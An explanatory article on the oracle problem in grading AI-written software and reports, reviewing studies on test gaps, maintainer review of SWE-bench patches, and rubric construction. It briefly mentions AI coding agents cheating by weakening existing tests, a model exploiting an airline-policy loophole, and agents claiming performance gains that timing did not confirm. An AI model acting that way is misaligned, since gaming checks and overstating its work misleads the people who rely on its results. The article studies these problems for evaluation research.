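# Grading whole software products and strategic reports with rubrics

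## Why is there no unit test for a finished product or a strategy report?

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work and a rule for combining the verdicts. Teachers have long marked essays this way. AI systems now produce complete applications, business cases and research reports. The people who build and test these systems have started grading this work with rubrics because no program can determine whether it is good.

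A *deliverable* is a finished piece of work that goes to someone who will use it, such as an application, a report or a financial model. A *criterion* is one statement in a rubric that the grader judges on its own, usually as met or not met, such as "the report names the authority that licenses importers". The grader may be a person or a *model grader*, a language model that gives verdicts on criteria or chooses between deliverables. An *automated check* is any test that a program can decide without judgment. The most familiar kind is the *unit test*, a small program that runs one small part of the software and checks its output against an expected value. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI models for programming, gives functions and classes as examples of such parts.

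A unit test can run a sorting function on the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. A few more tests, with an empty list and a list that contains repeats, will catch many of the usual mistakes. A program can also check the output for any other list, even if nobody has worked out the sorted order beforehand, because two conditions define sorting completely: no item in the output is larger than the one after it, and the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

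Now suppose the request is for a password manager, or for a report on whether a furniture company should enter the Brazilian market. Unit tests can check some parts of the password manager, just as they can check the sorting function. For example, a test can confirm that encrypting a password and then decrypting it returns the original. But the person who asked for the program wants to know whether to trust it with a bank login and whether an elderly parent could use it. The report has almost no parts that run, and there is no expected value to compare with a recommendation like "wait two years, then enter through a local distributor".

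### The oracle problem

Software testers ran into this difficulty decades before language models. They call whatever decides whether an output is correct a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester must know that 1900 was not a leap year to call the answer correct. The rule for leap years is public and short, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is expensive. Often, according to *The Test Oracle Problem in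 Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), the only way to check a result is to redo the system's work or pay for careful judgment of the result.

Barr and colleagues give the idea a formal shape that is useful later. An oracle *D* is a function that takes a record of what the tester did and what the system did in response, and returns true or false. It may be undefined for some records. Beside it they place an ideal oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody can have in any but trivial cases. Then for a record *a*:

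- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that whatever the oracle accepts really is right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that the oracle accepts everything that is right.

An unsound oracle passes bad work (a miss), and an incomplete one rejects good work (a false alarm). Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete.

Testing theory had assumed that testers have an oracle, a way to compare each output with a known correct one. In the classic paper on the subject, "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982), Elaine Weyuker argued that an oracle is seldom attainable in practice and may not exist at all. She called programs without one "non-testable." Testers have partial oracles instead, which Cem Kaner illustrates in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but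 anyone can tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

Kaner also retells a 1998 argument by the testing consultant Doug Hoffman that applies to even the simplest programs. If a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours, the test passes even though the program is plainly broken. The tester could add a time limit, but the program might also have corrupted memory, deleted a file or sent an unauthorized email, and no test checks everything that should have stayed the same. The sorting function's tests are therefore incomplete too, but they do check whether the output is sorted, which is nearly all that anyone wants from it. Tests of a deliverable often miss what the user cares about.

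### Where automated checks run out

There are several separate reasons for this, and they call for different remedies. Some of them yield to more or better tests.

One reason is that many different solutions are valid. Two good password managers can differ in layout, wording and the order of their screens. A test script that looks for a button labelled "Add login" will fail an application whose button shows a plus sign. This is a false alarm in the sense above, and Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists being "brittle to valid variations" as a weakness of code-based graders. In its example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, so a correct solution can fail if the tests look in one particular place. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025) also finds unit tests and scripted integration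 tests (tests of several parts working together) brittle and limited for whole generated applications, and proposes an AI agent that operates the application as a user would.

Better tests help. A tester can check properties instead of exact outputs, as with the two conditions for sorting, or state the file path in the task. For the password manager, a test can require that a saved login reappears after a restart, whatever the buttons look like, but a person or program still has to find the buttons. The market-entry report has few such properties to check. Entering through a distributor and building a factory can both be defensible, and no property that a program could compute distinguishes the defensible plans from the rest.

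Unwritten requirements cause the opposite error. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Microsoft method for building rubrics, shows how with an invented spreadsheet task. A user asks for a "Total" column. One solution puts a live formula in each row, and another computes the same numbers and pastes them in. Every total is right in both, but when the user later corrects a sales figure, only the first sheet updates. The user surely wanted the totals to update but never said so. Testers have tried to catalogue such expectations. A list by James Bach and Michael Bolton, which Kaner reproduces, includes consistency with comparable products, with the product's apparent purpose, with regulations and with what users expect. Kaner found the list useful for explaining a bug after the fact but nearly worthless for designing automated tests, because its items aren't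 specific enough for a program to check.

Once somebody has noticed a requirement, one more test may be enough to check it. A program can instantly tell a formula from a pasted number, for example. Noticing the requirement is harder, and adding more tests from the same source may not reveal what the earlier ones missed. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, with tests that the agents derived mostly from the same manuals. The agents' version of `less`, which displays text a screen at a time, passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests even though eleven of its options did nothing. In some cases the tests had checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents' version of `make`, which builds large programs from source code, passed every agent-written test and went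 through more than 20 rounds of audit by AI agents, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other real software packages, and fixing those gaps took about another week.

Those eleven options were in the manual, so this was a failure to test stated requirements, and unstated ones can only be harder to test. The case also supports testing of the right kind. Building the Linux kernel is a kind of automated check, and a very demanding one. It was informative because it was independent of the text that had guided both the program and its tests. There is a large stock of real work on which to try `make`, but less for a new password manager and none for a report on entering Brazil.

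Several qualities may also conflict. A password manager that locks itself after thirty seconds is safer than one that locks after an hour, but more annoying. A report that covers every competitor may be too long for a board to read. A program can measure many of these things quite well, such as seconds to lock, pages, and number of competitors named, but adding more tests won't determine how much annoyance a given gain in safety is worth. A program can apply a formula that weighs one against the other, but somebody has to choose the weights. An oracle that returns true or false is also a poor fit for work that can be better or worse. Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle that returns a number between 0 and 1, but that number is the chance that the behaviour is acceptable, not a measure of how good it is.

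What counts as right also depends on the user and the setting. Advice to enter Brazil at once could be sound for a multinational that can absorb the loss and reckless for a family firm that can afford only one attempt. Anthropic observes that a market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report each call for different standards of what is "comprehensive" or even "correct". Its guide describes a benchmark task about booking a flight, in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked this as a failure, but Anthropic describes it as a better solution for the user. It may well have been, though an airline that had deployed the model to apply its policy could reasonably consider it a failure. Fixing the user and the setting in advance turns some of these disputes into requirements that tests can check, but someone must first decide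 whose interests count.

A strategy also takes years to test. By the time the company learns whether it should have entered Brazil, the grade is no use to anyone choosing between two draft reports today. Even then, the company sees only the outcome of the choice it made. If it entered and lost money, staying out might have cost more, and a sensible plan can also fail through bad luck. A grader therefore has to judge the reasoning, by asking whether the assumptions are plausible and whether the plan survives if some of them are wrong. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, went further about public policy and said that answers to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". That is too strong for the furniture company, which has an agreed interest in avoiding bankruptcy and can be given a report that is wrong, such as one that ignores an import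 ban.

Delay is also a problem for software, though a smaller one. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone application and take it through Apple's review, and the main test of success was whether the application was ultimately published. This outcome is observable, but no unit test produces it. Publication is also weak evidence of whether another programmer could maintain the code a year later, and the same paper lists maintainability and long-run reliability among the open questions about AI-written software. Open-source maintainers reject some AI-written code that passes all its tests.

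The last reason is the time that grading takes. Where no automated oracle exists, a person has to check each output, which is slow. Barr and colleagues call this the "human oracle cost problem". For a deliverable, that person must usually be an expert, who has to read the whole thing and perhaps redo parts of it. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, a single comparison of deliverables took an expert more than an hour on average. Unlike the other reasons, this one leaves judgment available but slow to obtain. Automated checks help by rejecting some of the work before an expert reads it, and model graders may also help because they can read a long report in a fraction of the time.

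Using a model as the grader does not solve the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal ask what someone could cite to defend a given verdict. Two tests can look identical even though one encodes a written specification and the other encodes only a model's guess. In just over half of the studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle used no specification at all. Such an oracle can work where nobody has written a specification, but it leaves little to cite when someone disputes the result. A rubric that a person has written for the task gives the grader's verdict a basis outside the model, although the rubric itself can be bad.

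### What a program can still check in a report

Automated checks can still be useful for reports, because most reports mix claims that a program can verify or refute with claims that it cannot, often in the same paragraph. The claims in the report on Brazil might divide as follows.

| Part of the report | A program can decide | Judgment has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Financial model | Whether the sums are right and the totals are live formulas | Whether the growth rate is believable |
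| Document | Whether the file opens, has the requested format and keeps to the page limit | Whether a busy reader can find the argument |
| Citations | Whether the cited page exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the page supports the claim and deserves trust |
| Single facts | Whether a rival's stated revenue matches its accounts | Whether that rival is the one that matters |
| Recommendation | Whether a section with that heading is there | Whether it follows from the evidence and suits this company |

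Anthropic makes much the same distinction for AI agents that do research. An exact match is enough to grade a question such as what a company earned in its third quarter. A language model with a rubric grades whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts and whether the synthesis is coherent, and Anthropic advises calibrating that model frequently against expert judgment. Some of these checks are closer to mechanical than others. Two careful readers who check one sentence against one cited page will usually agree, but they may well disagree about whether an analysis is comprehensive.

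Failing one of the left-hand checks is stronger evidence than passing one. A wrong sum can overturn a recommendation and takes little effort to find, so it makes sense to run these checks before an expert opens the file. A pass is less informative because, as Hasanbeig and colleagues point out, one wrong reference in a spreadsheet can cancel another and leave the totals correct. Comparing the work with a finished reference solution can also mislead, since the reference may contain errors. In the same study, AI reviewers audited 19 spreadsheet tasks and found the benchmark's own reference solution wrong on 11. The researchers had picked those tasks because attempts by different models had exposed apparent faults in the rubric, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Still, these errors occurred in spreadsheets, where it at least makes sense to speak of a correct value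 for each cell.

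## How much do automated tests miss in software?

An open-source project's maintainers are the programmers who look after it and decide which outside changes to accept. Their decisions are a good standard for checking a test suite because they have to deal with any problems the tests miss. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

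The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI agent gets an issue (a bug report or request from the project's public records) and the code from before the developers resolved it. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch counts as correct if the tests for the issue, which failed before, now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own solution, which causes several of the problems described below.

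### METR's comparison of tests with maintainers

Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged (accepted into the main version of the code), and did not tell the reviewers where any patch came from. Reviewers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents weren't set up to write proper ones.

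METR included the human patches to measure how strict the reviewers were. The projects had merged all 47, but the reviewers accepted about 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. This adjusted score equals the model's share of good patches if reviewers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches too, the adjusted score is too high.

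On average across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or roughly 33% after the adjustment. METR counts every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

The reviewers rated the human patches, on average, 90% of the way to something they would merge, so many of their refusals were presumably over small things. The 68% baseline is therefore little reason to distrust them. When METR used a more lenient standard and passed any patch rated more than 80% of the way there, the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. A bigger worry is that there were only 47 human patches, so the true baseline could plausibly lie anywhere between about 54% and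 80%. METR's error margins leave this uncertainty out.

Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses how many rejections were for these functional errors, which tests are meant to catch. Tests are rarely written to catch problems like verbose code. The reasons for rejection also differed by model. The gains from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

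METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 is a smaller study with a finer breakdown. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis, and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches for five kinds of failure and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

| Kind of failure | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 patches that passed |
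|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is verbose or hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Four passing patches is a very small sample, since each one accounts for 25%. Still, the patches that passed were clearly better only in core function, which makes sense if the tests check nothing else. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the original developers took on the tasks. Both projects are mature and strict about documentation and formatting, and a smaller project might well have accepted some of these patches.

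METR does not claim that the models cannot pass review. In the March study, each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Agents do better in real projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that GitHub projects merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests (changes submitted for review) from AI agents. Those agents could revise their work, though, and people presumably filtered some of it before submitting it. About two thirds of the requests also came from one product, OpenAI's Codex.

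The March study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the reviewers worked without the automated tools that normally accompany a review. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its gap could reflect a strict reviewer as easily as a project that agents find hard. METR also found that test scores rose faster over time than merge rates. That difference is smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release, and METR treats it as weak evidence.

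### What newer models change

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. The newer studies cover narrower questions than METR's did. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, from 18 models including GPT-6 Astra. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. Of the surplus edits, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which METR had found lacking in 2025.

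To test whether the patches contained unnecessary code, the researchers removed each changed block in turn and reran the tests. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in an agent's patch were necessary, compared with 86.4% in a developer's patch. Under a stricter check that also compares the code's behavior with that of the developer's version, the agents were 4.5 points behind instead of 2.3 points ahead. That check may be unfair to the agents because it treats the developer's patch as the standard, but their lead clearly depends on which check is used.

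In the same study, the researchers directly measured what tests miss by planting 1,962 small bugs in patched code. The benchmark's tests caught 77.1% of them, and tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught another 5.2%. Nearly one in five got past both sets of tests, although planted bugs may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes agents make.

Agents still ignore many project conventions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contribution rules of the 12 SWE-bench projects into 823 small checking programs. One checks whether the first line of the note attached to a change stays within 71 characters. Four recent models broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work, while passing the functional tests on 75% to 94% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, broke 44.7%. A maintainer might not mind some of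 these violations, and some are probably checker errors, since human annotators accepted only 87.2% of the checkers in a sample. But a program can detect all of them, and the benchmark's tests missed them because nobody had written the rules as tests.

Newer models also seem more useful in practice. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that they speed up experienced programmers, whom the models of early 2025 had slowed down, although METR now considers its trial method unreliable. None of these studies updates METR's "roughly half", though FrontierCode, a benchmark with criteria written by maintainers (Hyrax, 2026), comes closer.

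*SWE-ABS* (2026) generated stronger tests to address two weaknesses in the SWE-bench tests. Some of the original tests never run the code that a patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

That figure probably overstates how much of the work is wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 60 patches to the web framework Django that the stronger tests had rejected and 30 that those tests had accepted. They reversed eight of the rejections, seven of them because the test required a detail of the official fix that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function. They also reversed three of the acceptances, which left 55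 patches that they considered wrong. For 32 of those, however, the issue may not require what the failing test checks, according to a language model's assessment.

In *SecProbe* (2026), experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing security patches incomplete. The experts saw only the patches on which two judges' ratings differed widely, so the true number may be higher.

### Tests that reject valid work

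In 2024 OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench often rejected valid work. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that many faulty tests had survived this screening.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the sample was not random. It found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

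One task is to make pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that gives its function another name fails with an import error. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

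Faulty tests can also pass a model that has seen the published fix and fail an equally capable one that has not. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the whole benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody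 reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

Some of these faults let incomplete fixes pass rather than reject good work. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little.

A random sample would give a better idea of the overall rates. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, randomly sampled 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that, according to the model's verdicts, the tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. The sample is small, the model's verdicts may be wrong, and Datacurve has an interest in the result.

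METR had also looked for cases where tests rejected valid work. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found such a case on only one issue. Selection explains most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the finding above.

If a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, nearly every model fails it every time. Faulty tasks are therefore concentrated among those that a strong model repeatedly fails, which is the group OpenAI examined. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and weaker models fail many fair tests because their code is wrong.

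METR and OpenAI also asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch that had failed the tests. That patch could be wrong even if the tests were flawed, or it could be correct but badly written.

The numbers are also closer than they look. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be nearly 20%. OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, so 16% of the benchmark's 500 are faulty if every unaudited problem is sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed. If the tests reject valid work more often than METR assumed, some of the patches it counted as failures were good, and its 24-point gap is somewhat too wide.

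### What tests do better than judgment

METR notes that automated tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review. Goel and colleagues split their SWE-bench patches into more than 30,000 pieces and used tests to find which ones mattered, whereas METR had to pay maintainers by the hour to read a few hundred patches.

Automated tests are also repeatable. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) attributes the wide use of test scores to how easy they are to reproduce and compare. The same patch will normally get the same result next year, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. A failed test is also hard to argue with, because anyone can run it again. People can still dispute whether the test is fair, as OpenAI did with `get_annotation`, but they can read the code to settle what it requires.

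Reviewers also miss things that a program could measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 30 changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster and that maintainers merged. When the researchers timed them, 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with these changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they didn't show that the new code was faster.

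Model reviewers are cheaper than maintainers but not yet a dependable substitute. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 45% of the patches that the researchers considered wrong, and two smaller Claude models accepted slightly more.

### From a patch to a whole product

The human patches in METR's March sample changed about 17 lines on average, but a whole password manager would need thousands. A patch also goes into a project that already has a design, written conventions and years of tests, while a new product starts with none of these.

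The tasks in METR's 2025 study were larger, with human-written changes averaging over 500 lines, and none of the reviewed patches was fit to merge. Task size may not be the reason, because that study also used an older model and different reviewers, and it counted missing tests against the agent. Goel and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by repeating their analysis on 113 longer tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. About a fifth of the code blocks in an average DeepSWE patch could be removed without any test failing, compared with little more than a tenth on SWE-bench Verified. The developers' own patches showed a similar increase, which suggests that tests leave a larger share of the code unchecked on larger tasks.

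## Where do the criteria for a particular use come from?

Each reason METR's maintainers gave for rejecting a patch, such as ignoring the project's conventions, could become a criterion for judging later patches. A new password manager has no history of reviews, so its graders must find criteria elsewhere.

The easiest source of criteria is a general list. Accuracy, clarity and completeness matter in nearly every deliverable, so an organisation can write such criteria once and reuse them for years. But the grader has to work out what they mean for each task. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts two criteria for medical advice. "Include all relevant clinical facts" suits any medical question, but only someone who knows the relevant facts can apply it. A criterion for one particular question might instead require guidance on the acetaminophen (paracetamol)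 dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. Anyone can check whether an answer includes that guidance and, if the criterion states the correct dose, whether the number is right.

Task-specific criteria take more work, because an expert has to write a new set for every task. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task, and *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades research reports, has 2,593 criteria in all. Scores are also harder to compare across tasks, because a 70% score measures different things on different lists.

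A specific criterion can also be too narrow. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had three language models judge whether criteria for 100 moral-reasoning cases were broadly applicable. All three rejected 23.8% of the human-written criteria, compared with 5.8% of the AI-written ones. The human-written criteria may have reflected personal preferences, or the judges, being models themselves, may have favored the way models write criteria.

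Many rubrics therefore combine the two, with general dimensions that stay the same and specific criteria under each.

### Starting from known failures

An expert writing criteria usually begins with the ways such work has gone wrong before. For example, a consultant who has seen companies forget the cost of translating product labels will add that cost to the list. Similarly, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues note in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that instructors often update their rubrics to reflect common errors as they mark more assignments.

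The same paper includes a small test of how much it helps to have a person choose the criteria. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 product descriptions from Amazon listings and reviews, and the researchers graded them. One system, SPADE, chose criteria and wrote checks without human input. Its nine checks caught 49% of the bad descriptions. The other, EvalGen, let a person edit the criteria first, and its four checks caught 73%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. SPADE's checks included a search for phrases such as "never order", which seems a poor way to detect negative remarks. In a second test, on summaries of medical calls, EvalGen used three checks instead of SPADE's five but caught no more bad outputs. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and the two systems also selected their checks differently, so human input may explain only part of the difference.

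### Having a model draft the criteria

Experts are expensive, so many teams have a language model write the criteria. If the model is given only the task, it tends to miss many criteria that people would write. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best automatic method recovered 53.8% of the human-written criteria, and even that method started from general criteria that people had curated. In one example, the task was infeasible, and under the human criteria the answer had to state this. The model's criteria checked details such as the use of specific software libraries, so an answer that only looked complete passed.

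*RubricRAG* (2026) found that a model wrote more human-like medical criteria after seeing human rubrics for similar questions. But the task may not state the purpose of the assessment. In a set of student answers that *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) examined, the human rubrics counted how many scientific questions a student had posed, while the generated ones rewarded depth of understanding. Both are reasonable criteria, and only the teacher knows which one the exercise was meant to assess.

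In software, a model can find some of the missing context in the code. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. For each task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the issue, searched the project's code and wrote a list of criteria, without access to the hidden tests or the official fix. The criteria covered four dimensions:

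- whether the edits are small, local and sufficient
- whether the patch does what the issue describes
- whether it avoids cheating, such as weakening existing tests
- whether the code will behave as intended when it runs

Each criterion had a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). GPT-5 then read each patch and marked every criterion as met or not, without running any code.

To see whether the scores could identify good patches, the researchers had two smaller models attempt each of the 500 tasks 16 times. They picked the highest-scoring patch for each task and checked it with the benchmark's tests.

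| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B: tasks solved | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a model's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By a rubric written without seeing the code | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| By a rubric written after exploring the code | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the benchmark's own tests (the best possible result) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

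Exploring the code added 4.0 points for one model and 1.4 for the other. Without it, the rubric was slightly worse than a direct estimate on the first model's patches.

The criteria also became more concrete. For one parser bug, the model that hadn't seen the code wrote that the patch should target the code that handles relational operators and leave unrelated operators alone. After exploring the code, the model required a new method called `visit_Compare` in a particular class. That criterion is much easier to check, but it would fail a correct patch that solved the problem differently, as with the pylint test for `get_annotation`. The developers' own fixes scored only 82% on average, and they repeatedly lost points on the criteria about where and how much to edit.

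Some criteria caught problems that the tests missed. One patch stopped the plotting library matplotlib from crashing when it saved a figure containing a small inset chart. It did so by treating the inset as having no size, so the inset's position had no effect on the saved figure. The patch passed the tests but failed the rubric's criterion on correct positioning.

Raghavendra and colleagues tried to measure how common such useful criteria were in a sample of 100 tasks. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, 54% of the failures pointed to something substantive, such as a cause left unfixed. The other 46% were of little use, often because the criteria required one particular fix. Where the rubric and the tests agreed, 78% of the judgments were useful. GPT-5 assigned all of these labels and had also graded the patches, so the percentages don't show whether a programmer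 would find the criteria useful. The patch-selection experiment doesn't depend on those labels, but it doesn't count faults that the rubrics catch and SWE-bench's tests miss.

### Merging several drafts

Most office work has no code to explore. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 simulated office computers at Microsoft, each with an invented owner, coworkers and files. An AI agent spent more than eight hours on each computer, doing what would be about a month of human work.

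To grade the results for one computer, the researchers ran the same simulation five times. After each run, a model drafted a rubric from the deliverables, the objectives of the work, and what the simulated colleagues had asked for. The researchers then merged the five drafts, because a rubric based on one run might be too narrow.

One of the merged rubrics, for a tool that rebalances clients' investments, has 55 criteria worth 176 points. Only 6 come from the written specification. Another 24 come from exchanges with the colleagues, including a requirement to give cash its own target instead of treating it like bonds. Professional expertise is the source of 11, including one that the correlations assumed for a market crisis must match across all the documents. The remaining 14 concern general quality or specific reference figures. If real office work is similar, a rubric based only on the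 written request would omit most of the criteria that matter.

On a sample of 100 computers, most scores fell between 60% and 80%. This suggests that the criteria were neither trivial nor impossible for that agent, but wrong criteria could produce the same range. The five runs also used the same setup, so they may all miss the same things.

### Comparing different attempts

RubricCraft, the Microsoft method that introduced the "Total" column example, needs varied attempts at the same task, so several agents attempt it, ideally with different models and settings. A model grader applies a draft rubric to every attempt and cites evidence for each verdict. Another model checks the verdicts for suspicious patterns and compares the attempts for differences that no criterion covers. A third model edits the rubric, and the grader applies the new version, preferably to the same attempts so that any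 change in score comes from the rubric.

Hasanbeig and colleagues look for four defects:

- An *unfair* criterion fails work that does what the user asked. In one real task, the user wanted typed-in numbers replaced with formulas where appropriate. A model replaced a typed rate of 0.053 with a link to another sheet that gives the same rate. The benchmark's checker counted this as an error because the reference solution had kept the typed number, and a criterion copied from that reference would be unfair in the same way.
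- An *incomplete* rubric has no criterion for a difference that matters. The "Total" column rubric was incomplete because it did not require live formulas.
- A *non-discriminative* criterion gets the same verdict on every attempt. All three attempts in that example added a column labelled "Total", so checking for the label did not separate them.
- An *ambiguous* criterion leaves the verdict to the grader's interpretation. The example's rubric also says that no other sheet may be modified, and one attempt restyled a header on another sheet. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether that counts.

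A criterion that doesn't distinguish between attempts may still be worth keeping. Every attempt might leave the user's other data intact, but the user would want to know about one that didn't. Clarifying an ambiguous criterion requires asking the user, for example, whether restyling a header is acceptable. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewording unclear criteria without human labels made model graders agree more with each other but not with people.

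The main experiment used 259 spreadsheet tasks, with solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong solutions (those with fewer than 80% of the required cells right), compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from just the task and the original workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the solutions that the benchmark's checker accepted, while the simpler rubrics failed 2.6%.

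This is a real improvement, but it is little evidence on whether comparing attempts helps. In that experiment, RubricCraft usually had only one attempt, and its first drafts did about as well as the repaired versions. RubricCraft also had more detailed instructions and could see how the reference solution differed from the original file, which the simpler rubrics' author could not. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gain to these advantages.

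In a second experiment, which is a better test of the idea, the researchers repaired the same first drafts using solutions from all three models. This changed 29 rubrics, 20 of which had seemed fine after a single attempt. AI reviewers audited 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made. If every attempt contains the same error, comparing them won't expose it, and their agreement can make a correct criterion look unfair. The researchers also had no separate set of solutions to test the repaired rubrics on.

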